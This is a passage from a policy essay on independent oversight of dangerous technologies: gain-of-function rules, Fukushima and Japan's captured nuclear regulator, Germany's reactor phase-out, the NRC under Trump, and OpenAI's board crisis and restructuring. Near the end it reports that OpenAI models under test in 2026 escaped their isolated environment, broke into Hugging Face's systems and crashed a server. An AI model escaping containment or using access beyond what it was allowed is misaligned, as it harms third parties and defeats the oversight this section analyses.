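Anger may have had more influence on how broadly officials applied the order. Lipsitch cited a *Washington Post* report that the administration wanted more research banned because it had not banned enough. That looks more like a wish to punish a field than an attempt to measure risk, but general hostility to research spending could also explain it, and nobody has distinguished the two motives. Anger had also damaged the earlier system. Health officials told GAO that they kept reviewers' names secret partly because staff had received threats over gain-of-function research, which made it harder for outsiders to trust the reviews.

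Trump's order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, but the 2026 policy states that stopping all such work in the United States would take new legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science grants must report their privately funded projects, while those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Laboratories abroad that do not use American money can ignore the ban. A later president could also replace the policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would establish a review board by law, which would make the board harder for one administration to abolish.

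## Nuclear power after Fukushima: public fear and independent regulators

American officials who review pathogen research work for the same government that pays for it. Japan had a similar conflict of interest in nuclear power. At the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was responsible for licensing and inspecting the country's reactors, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted them. Japan had formally delegated reactor safety to NISA without protecting it from the people it most needed to resist.

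### A captured regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its backup generators. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for a wave of about 6 metres. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

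In 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied a government earthquake forecast to the site and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and they told NISA about the figure only four days before the accident.

Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In its July 2012 report, the inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed regulatory capture, an idea the economist George Stigler had made well known in 1971. An industry has a lot to gain from favourable rules, while most citizens have little reason to follow the details, so the regulator hears mainly from the industry and can be captured without anyone taking a bribe. In Japan the power companies knew more about their reactors than NISA did. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry, and some took jobs with power companies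 when they retired. An official who forced an expensive shutdown would have made trouble for his colleagues and perhaps for a future employer.

The inquiry traced several decisions to this relationship. In the early 1990s a government safety panel asked power companies to help explain why they did not need to prepare for a long loss of all electricity. By 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami could cause such a loss at Fukushima Daiichi, but NISA did not make the company act. NISA also learned of emergency measures that American regulators had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not pass them on. The inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

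Kurokawa's introduction to the English version also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Deference to superiors probably discouraged objections, but culture alone is a poor explanation. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and survived, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. That company shared TEPCO's national culture and regulator. Regulatory capture also occurs outside Japan. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one American agency both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety.

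It is less certain that a tougher regulator would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to compensate evacuees, because the tsunami was larger than forecast and came from a different direction. A sea wall based on the forecast would probably not have stopped it. The ruling is less convincing about cheaper precautions, such as watertight rooms for the generators, which one judge raised in a dissent.

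### What Japan changed in 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, for fixed terms. The new body is attached to the environment ministry, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It can also make owners of existing reactors meet new standards, which NISA had little power to do.

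The authority has used its independence. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two years. In November 2024 it issued its first rejection under the new standards, refusing to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the owner could not rule out an active fault underneath.

The government still puts pressure on the authority, however. In 2023 the authority voted four to one to accept a plan that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years, and some commissioners complained that they had been working to a deadline set by others. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, did not think the change improved safety. The rules protected his right to vote against it but could not prevent the government's timetable from affecting the discussion.

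### Dread risk and probability neglect

Psychologists were studying the fear of nuclear power decades before Fukushima. In 1979 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th, well below X-rays.

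The students and League members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in a normal year than anything else on the list, but they worried about a disastrous year. In a 1987 paper, Slovic used people's ratings of many different risks to describe what such hazards have in common. People tended to dread the same hazards that they thought they had little control over, expected to cause a catastrophe, and believed put people at risk other than those who benefited. He called this combination dread risk. The higher a hazard scored on it, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate that hazard, and nuclear power scored near the top.

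In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a different mechanism, which he called probability neglect. He argued that people who feel strongly about a bad outcome focus on it and give little thought to its likelihood. He relied partly on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks.

| What people wanted to avoid | Typical payment to avoid a 1% chance | Typical payment to avoid a 99% chance |
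|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Payments to avoid losing money rose 18-fold as the loss became almost certain, while payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If fear of a meltdown works the same way, evidence that an accident is ten times less likely will do little to reassure people.

The experiment was hypothetical, and it gave people the probabilities. The chance of a real meltdown isn't known exactly, so the public has to trust the estimates of companies and regulators, and the Japanese inquiry had shown that both had played down a known danger. Some apparent probability neglect may therefore be reasonable distrust of the people supplying the probability.

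### Germany's reversal

Germany had planned since the early 2000s to close its reactors by about 2022. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to let them run longer, some into the 2030s. Within days of the Fukushima accident, the government suspended that decision and took eight reactors offline. An estimated 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests over the following weeks, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020).

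The accident had not made German reactors more dangerous. Merkel, a physicist by training, said it had changed her view of the remaining risk because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. She also had an election coming in the state of Baden-Württemberg, where her party lost power on 27 March after almost 58 years. Fear had made Kennedy more cautious during the missile crisis, but Merkel also had to respond to voters' fear, so it is hard to tell how much of her reversal came from her own judgment.

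Merkel's government took advice from two bodies. The Reactor Safety Commission, a technical panel, found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts, although some older ones were vulnerable to a plane crash. The other body, an ethics commission of 17 people, included bishops, politicians, academics and business leaders but no nuclear engineers. It reported on 30 May 2011 that Germany could and should give up nuclear power within ten years. Some members thought that no benefit could justify the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, while others were willing to weigh that risk against those of other energy sources. The two groups agreed on closure because both believed that safer alternatives were available.

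Consulting an ethics commission was at most a procedural rule, since the government could ignore its advice. The government had also taken the eight reactors offline before the commission first met. Parliament voted for the phase-out by a large majority in June. The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but Russia had cut its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine, so the government let the reactors run until 15 April 2023.

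In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of German residents supported the nuclear phase-out. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent thought it was wrong to close the country's last reactors. The two surveys asked different questions, but the change suggests that the fear of 2011 had faded, or that worry about energy supplies had displaced it. The eight reactors closed in 2011 could not be reopened, and the law committed later governments to a decision made within four months of the accident.

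### Counting the deaths from closing reactors

In a 2020 paper covering the years to 2017, Jarvis and colleagues examined what had replaced Germany's lost nuclear electricity. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, fuel prices, and wind and solar output, then used it to predict each plant's production with and without the phase-out. Because the closures resulted from politics rather than changes in the electricity market, they could attribute the difference to the phase-out with some confidence.

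| Source of electricity | Average yearly change due to the phase-out |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 terawatt-hours (−38%) |
| Hard coal | +28.5 terawatt-hours (+32%) |
| Net imports | +10.2 terawatt-hours (+37%) |
| Gas | +8.3 terawatt-hours (+26%) |

Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution from the phase-out, mostly from burning hard coal, killed more than 1,100 people a year. Valuing each life at $7.9 million, they put the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, most of it from these deaths. They put the benefit from avoided accidents and nuclear waste at about $0.2 billion. Multiplying the usual estimate of those risks by ten raised the benefit to $2 billion.

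The death toll is quite uncertain. A second method, which used readings from pollution monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a fossil-fuel plant, gave about half the mortality cost. Another study, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, found that keeping the reactors would have avoided 5,800 deaths, or about 480 a year if that total covers the 12 years to 2023. Jarvis and colleagues lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the 2022 published version of their paper, so the original 1,100 deaths a year is better read as a high estimate than a central one.

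Coal killed these people, and Germany could have closed its coal plants faster. Defenders of the phase-out can fairly criticize German energy policy on these grounds, but closing nuclear plants before coal plants still did harm. A stronger objection is that the phase-out encouraged investment in wind and solar power. When Jarvis and colleagues tested a generous version of this argument, the yearly cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

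They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have shut ten years later, so that the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. A high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The closures would break even if the chance of one such accident in Germany during that time was

$250 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 0.33

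One study put the chance of an accident this bad somewhere in the world at 50 per cent every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors. If its reactors were of average safety, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was about 1 per cent at most. The break-even chance drops to about 8 per cent using the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, and treating a euro as a dollar, but that is still about eight times the estimated chance.

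In Japan the harm came through higher electricity prices. All the country's reactors stopped after the accident, and power companies bought imported fuel to replace them. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions, since prices rose much more in those that had depended heavily on nuclear power. People there used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The study attributed about 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population.

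Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. Radiation has killed very few people so far, if any, but the evacuation killed more than a thousand, many of them elderly patients moved in a hurry. The deaths in the 21 cities roughly equal that number, so the conclusion depends on similar effects in the rest of the country. Extending the estimate in proportion to population gives about 4,600 deaths, but smaller towns may have responded differently. The government was also urging everyone to save electricity, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of price.

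Japan's reactors stayed shut partly because people feared radiation. The new authority also had to write its standards and then check each reactor against them, and some local governments and courts blocked restarts. Few people would have believed NISA, the previous regulator, if it had declared the reactors safe in 2012. Regulatory capture before the accident therefore contributed to some of the deaths from the shutdown.

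### What death counts leave out

In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) suggests that the German phase-out stayed popular partly because a nuclear accident is visible, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) makes a similar comparison with transport in France, where road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year but train and plane crashes cause more emotion.

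The philosopher Sabine Roeser objects to treating such emotions as mistakes. In *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, she criticises both a technocratic approach, which dismisses public fear, and a populist one, which follows it without examination. She argues that emotions point to values. Indignation can reveal that a risk is unfair, and fear can reveal that nobody consulted the people exposed to the risk. Cost-benefit analysis usually adds up the harm without accounting for who suffers it or whether they agreed.

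Fukushima supports her argument, because the plant supplied the Tokyo region while the people who lost their homes mostly bought electricity from another company. A count of deaths also leaves out the harm done when a whole town empties at once and people lose their neighbours, schools and work together. This gives some reason to treat a concentrated disaster as worse than the same number of scattered deaths. Slovic's findings fit this view too, since unfairness and lack of control are part of dread risk.

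But coal pollution is also unfair, because the people who breathe it haven't agreed to it either. Lignite mining in Germany has destroyed entire villages. The weak public reaction to these harms shows that emotions are an unreliable guide to fairness. The risk of catastrophe is a more promising defence of the phase-out. But on the figures above, someone would have to consider a nuclear accident at least eight times as bad as its $750 billion cost to justify closing the reactors early.

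Roeser accepts that emotions can rest on errors. In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility* (2023), Roeser and Steinert propose starting discussions with people's emotions, then testing those emotions against scientific evidence, argument and other people's feelings. Participants might imagine being someone else affected by the decision, or the official making it. In Germany this would have meant imagining life beside a coal plant as well as a reactor. The proposal is reasonable, but Roeser and Steinert acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how to include emotions systematically in policy.

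### Central banks and reactor regulators

An independent regulator can order a higher sea wall when a ministry would rather avoid the expense, and it can publish risk estimates that people have reason to believe. But it cannot settle how much worse it is to lose a town than to shorten thousands of lives slightly, because that depends on values as well as engineering. Germany's technical panel never had the power to decide whether the country should use nuclear power, and most democracies would leave that choice to elected politicians.

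Central banks provide the best evidence that delegation can work. Before an election, politicians are tempted to keep interest rates low because the extra jobs come before the inflation. Giving the decision to a bank with its own legal mandate is meant to remove that temptation. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no apparent loss of economic growth.

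A 1992 study of up to 72 countries by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti measured central banks' independence both in law and in practice. It scored legal independence on criteria such as the length of the governor's term and who could dismiss him. These scores helped predict inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. How often governors actually lost their jobs was a better predictor in developing countries, because a long legal term did little to protect a governor's independence if presidents regularly replaced governors anyway.

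Even this evidence has a selection problem. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries with powerful opponents of inflation, especially banks and other financial firms, tend both to have low inflation and to grant their central banks independence. If so, some of the low inflation credited to independence is due to those opponents.

Reactor safety is much harder to test than inflation control, because inflation figures arrive every month, while meltdowns, like nuclear wars, are too rare for a clean record to prove much. If an independent regulator cut the yearly chance of a serious accident at each reactor from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, a country with 50 reactors would have a 90 per cent chance of going 20 years without one, up from 82 per cent.

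Researchers can count emergency shutdowns and minor faults instead, but a captured regulator may record fewer of them. It is also unclear what counts as success for a nuclear regulator. A central bank can visibly miss its inflation target in either direction, but a regulator that never approved a reactor would have a perfect safety record. Deaths from the coal burned instead would not appear in its statistics.

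### Bringing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closer to the president

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation long before Japan did. The Atomic Energy Commission had done both until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

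President Trump has weakened this separation since 2025. In February of that year, he ordered independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House for review. In May, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging nuclear power. In June, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

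The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved quickly to rewrite its rules in 2026. That summer it published a 553-page licensing proposal (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* lists eight proposed rules with comment periods in July and August alone. People outside the industry who wanted to examine all eight had to do so at the same time, which gave an advantage to companies with specialist staff.

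In October the NRC finished its first major reactor rule change under the order. Companies applying for a commercial licence can now use test results from reactor projects run by the Energy Department or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the one tested. The NRC therefore still formally makes its own judgment, but E&E News reported in July 2025 that a representative of Trump's Department of Government Efficiency told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that those departments had tested.

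A rule announced in November 2026 narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress created to give the NRC independent advice. The panel will concentrate on new designs and on questions important to safety. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Reviews of familiar designs can still matter, though they may well waste experts' time. Fukushima Daiichi had a familiar design, and its weakness lay in how the owner had fitted that design to the site.

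Supporters of closer presidential direction argue that the NRC has been too cautious. The United States has completed only a handful of reactors in recent decades, and the German evidence suggests that people die when coal replaces nuclear power. An unelected commission has little reason to consider those deaths, because the public will blame it for an accident but not for a reactor that nobody built. A president answers to voters for both outcomes. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says rising demand for electricity requires faster decisions, and that "independence does not mean isolation" (quoted in Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

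Opponents reply that a president who has promised many new reactors has the same conflict of interest as Japan's economy ministry. Commissioners who can lose their jobs at any time may approve a doubtful design without being told to. Central bankers in developing countries were similarly insecure, because they could not rely on the terms of office written into law. A serious accident would also hurt the industry, since it would revive public fear and leave no trusted regulator to address it.

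The case for faster licensing is stronger than the case for presidential control. Congress had already told the NRC to work more efficiently when it passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act in 2024. In May 2025 the agency approved a new NuScale reactor design ahead of schedule, in a review that began long before Trump's order. Congress could have added staff and deadlines while leaving the commissioners' protection intact.

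The NRC's future refusals will partly show how independent it is. In January 2022 it rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because the company had supplied too little safety information. If the agency still rejects incomplete applications when a deadline is close, its staff can probably still resist pressure. A run of approvals would be harder to interpret, because companies may have learned to submit better applications.

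## OpenAI's board and its chief executive

American reactor regulators are independent in law but can lose their jobs if they displease the president. The directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had an undisputed legal power to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of those who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

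### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Building AGI soon looked too expensive to fund with donations. In 2019 the nonprofit therefore created a commercial subsidiary that capped investors' returns, as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) recounts. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

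The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to shareholders, as they would in an ordinary company, and the company warned investors that it had no obligation to make a profit. Most were independent directors, who held no shares. In theory, having nothing to gain from a risky product would leave them free to stop it. The board's strongest check on the chief executive was its power to dismiss him.

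This design also left the directors without natural allies. Investors supplied the money and employees did the work, and both stood to gain from growth. The public was supposed to benefit from the board's caution but had no role in the company.

### Fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep AGI out of one person's hands. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. By 2016 DeepMind was causing Musk "extreme mental stress", according to emails quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship".

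Fear led OpenAI's founders to join a race, whereas it had made Kennedy more cautious in 1962. To someone who believes a rival will build a dangerous machine anyway, building it first can seem like the careful choice. The founders soon began to worry about each other in the same way.

In 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company and then quarrelled over who would run it. Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him. His own message was more qualified, according to screenshots described by NBC Bay Area. He wanted to "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but said this would "change quickly" once the board had 12 to 16 members.

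Musk offered to bind himself later, but he would have been in charge when the time came to keep the promise. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him in September that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that he said he didn't want such control but had bargained as if it were extremely important to him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the email, in which they also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. The bargaining theory of anger predicts this kind of threat to withdraw cooperation.

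Brockman's private journal is the best evidence that status mattered too. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints long extracts from it. In November 2017 he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". In the same notes he looked forward to raising money because "we'll really have shown him that we can outperform him". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

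Altman testified in 2026 that the founders had not wanted AGI to be "under the control of any one person", as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Brockman's journal is more revealing than what the founders said in court, because he was not writing for an audience. But Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each chose which parts to publicise, so the extracts can't show how much Brockman usually thought about beating Musk.

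Musk left the board in February 2018, after proposing to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others may have refused him control because they feared a dictator or because they wanted to run OpenAI themselves. The messages contain evidence of both motives.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chairman Brockman, and the chief scientist Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left that year without being replaced, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Sutskever later testified that he had by then been building a case for months that Altman was habitually deceptive.

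On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board said in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he quit that afternoon (TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

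On Saturday investors began pressing the board to bring Altman back. The most important was Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion and whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly supported Altman (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had followed a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with wrongdoing, finances or safety.

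Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, wearing a guest badge. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

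Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. The old board won two concessions, which were that Altman and Brockman would stay off the new board for the time being and that an outside law firm would review what had happened.

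### Why the directors gave way

The directors still had their legal power. Even after Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors had supported the dismissal and had not withdrawn their support, and no shareholder could vote them out. They gave way because they expected to be left in charge of a company without employees. There are four common explanations for the employees' revolt, and the order of events helps distinguish between them.

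Money is the simplest explanation for the employees' revolt. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. As an invented example, suppose an employee's shares would be worth $1 million if the company survived and nothing if it collapsed. If she thought survival was 90 per cent likely with Altman and 30 per cent likely without him, his return would be worth $600,000 to her, even if she disliked him. The revolt could also reinforce itself, because an employee who expected more colleagues to leave would think the company less likely to survive without Altman, and would have more to gain from his return.

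Loyalty explains the first resignations better than financial self-interest does. Brockman and the three researchers left on Friday, before anyone had offered them jobs at Microsoft and when leaving could only make their shares less valuable. It is harder to know how many of the 700 employees who signed the letter acted out of loyalty. When nearly everyone has signed, a missing name stands out, and Business Insider reported that December that some employees had felt pressured to sign.

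The board's poor explanation made both problems worse. Employees who might have accepted the decision had only one sentence about candour to weigh against what they knew of Altman. The directors gave few details because they were keeping their sources' confidence, and they had acted in secret because they thought Altman would work against them if he found out. But secrecy meant they could not try to win over Microsoft or the senior staff beforehand.

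Microsoft's offer probably decided the outcome, though it came too late to start the revolt. On Sunday night the directors were still resisting after two days of pressure from investors and executives. They conceded after the offer had made the threat of a mass departure credible. Many employees reportedly did not want to work at Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff. In a message published by OpenAI, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders because they "were ready to welcome all of us" if he could not return.

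The employees may have been right. They knew the company better than the part-time directors did, and their revolt could count as a second group overruling a bad decision. But because they owned shares in the company, they were poor judges of whether the board should put something else ahead of the value of those shares.

### Trust or safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving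 Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

Taylor told reporters that the review also found the old board had acted in good faith, according to Daily Journal. But Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. The company published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

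Toner and McCauley answered in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In May 2024 Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found no safety concern behind the dismissal.

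Both accounts can be true. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but part-time directors rely on the chief executive to tell them if one is. If they can't believe him, they can't supervise safety. Pakistan's prime minister had a similar problem before the Kargil war, when he could not check what the army told him.

In an article for *The Economist* that month, Toner and McCauley concluded that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Their defeat supports that view, although a board that had prepared its case and secured allies might have survived the same pressure.

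### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable projects. In practice, OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities with assets in the state. After both intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The revised restructuring took effect that October.

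The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, a stake then worth $130 billion. Investors' profits were no longer capped. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the division of powers.

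| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation's board alone |
| Removing them | The foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
| Changing the company's mission | The company, with the foundation's written approval |
| Judging whether a model is safe enough to release | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| Halting a release on safety grounds | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

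Day to day, an internal staff group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or his designate decides whether those safeguards are good enough (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can overrule him and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

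That last rule would be hard to enforce, because nobody can see a director's motives. OpenAI's leaders have long argued that good products serve the mission, so a director who wants a profitable release can sincerely believe that the mission requires it.

Shareholders have limited power to remove directors. They can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics. If every share carries one vote and the foundation objects, the other shareholders, who hold 74 per cent of the shares, would need 67 per cent of all votes, or about nine-tenths of their own. Microsoft owned 27 per cent after the restructuring, so they would also need its support.

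Overlapping membership is a bigger weakness. The foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the company's, but most of them sit on both boards. The agreement required only two people to serve on the foundation's board alone. The first was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The second, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners, points out that they are only two of the foundation's 11 directors. The foundation's board may also give up the special shares that carry its control if it gives California's attorney general 21 days' notice. Most of the people making that decision would also be directors of the company.

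Even a director who thinks only of the foundation has a financial reason to favour growth. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140 billion in OpenAI shares and $27 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a release lowered the share price by 1 per cent, the shares alone would lose $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum the foundation has said it will spend in a year. The foundation will also receive extra shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this arrangement rewards speed when caution would be better.

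### What the Musk trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, when he already owned a competing AI company, xAI. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He wanted a court to remove them, reverse the restructuring and award up to $134 billion to the nonprofit.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had been public since 2019. Musk said he had understood what was happening only in late 2022. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers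 accepted it and dismissed his claims.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. The trial also left open whether a donor can challenge such a conversion, which is normally the job of state attorneys general. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety.

Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He did not lose on the merits, but time limits matter here because by 2024 other people had invested billions in the structure he wanted to undo. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

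### The safety committee in use

The trial produced the best evidence so far on whether the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The public does not know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

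On 21 July that year, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and staff resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

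OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release. But its part-time directors can act only on what they are told, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had staff of its own. It therefore depends on the company for information, as the old board depended on Altman.

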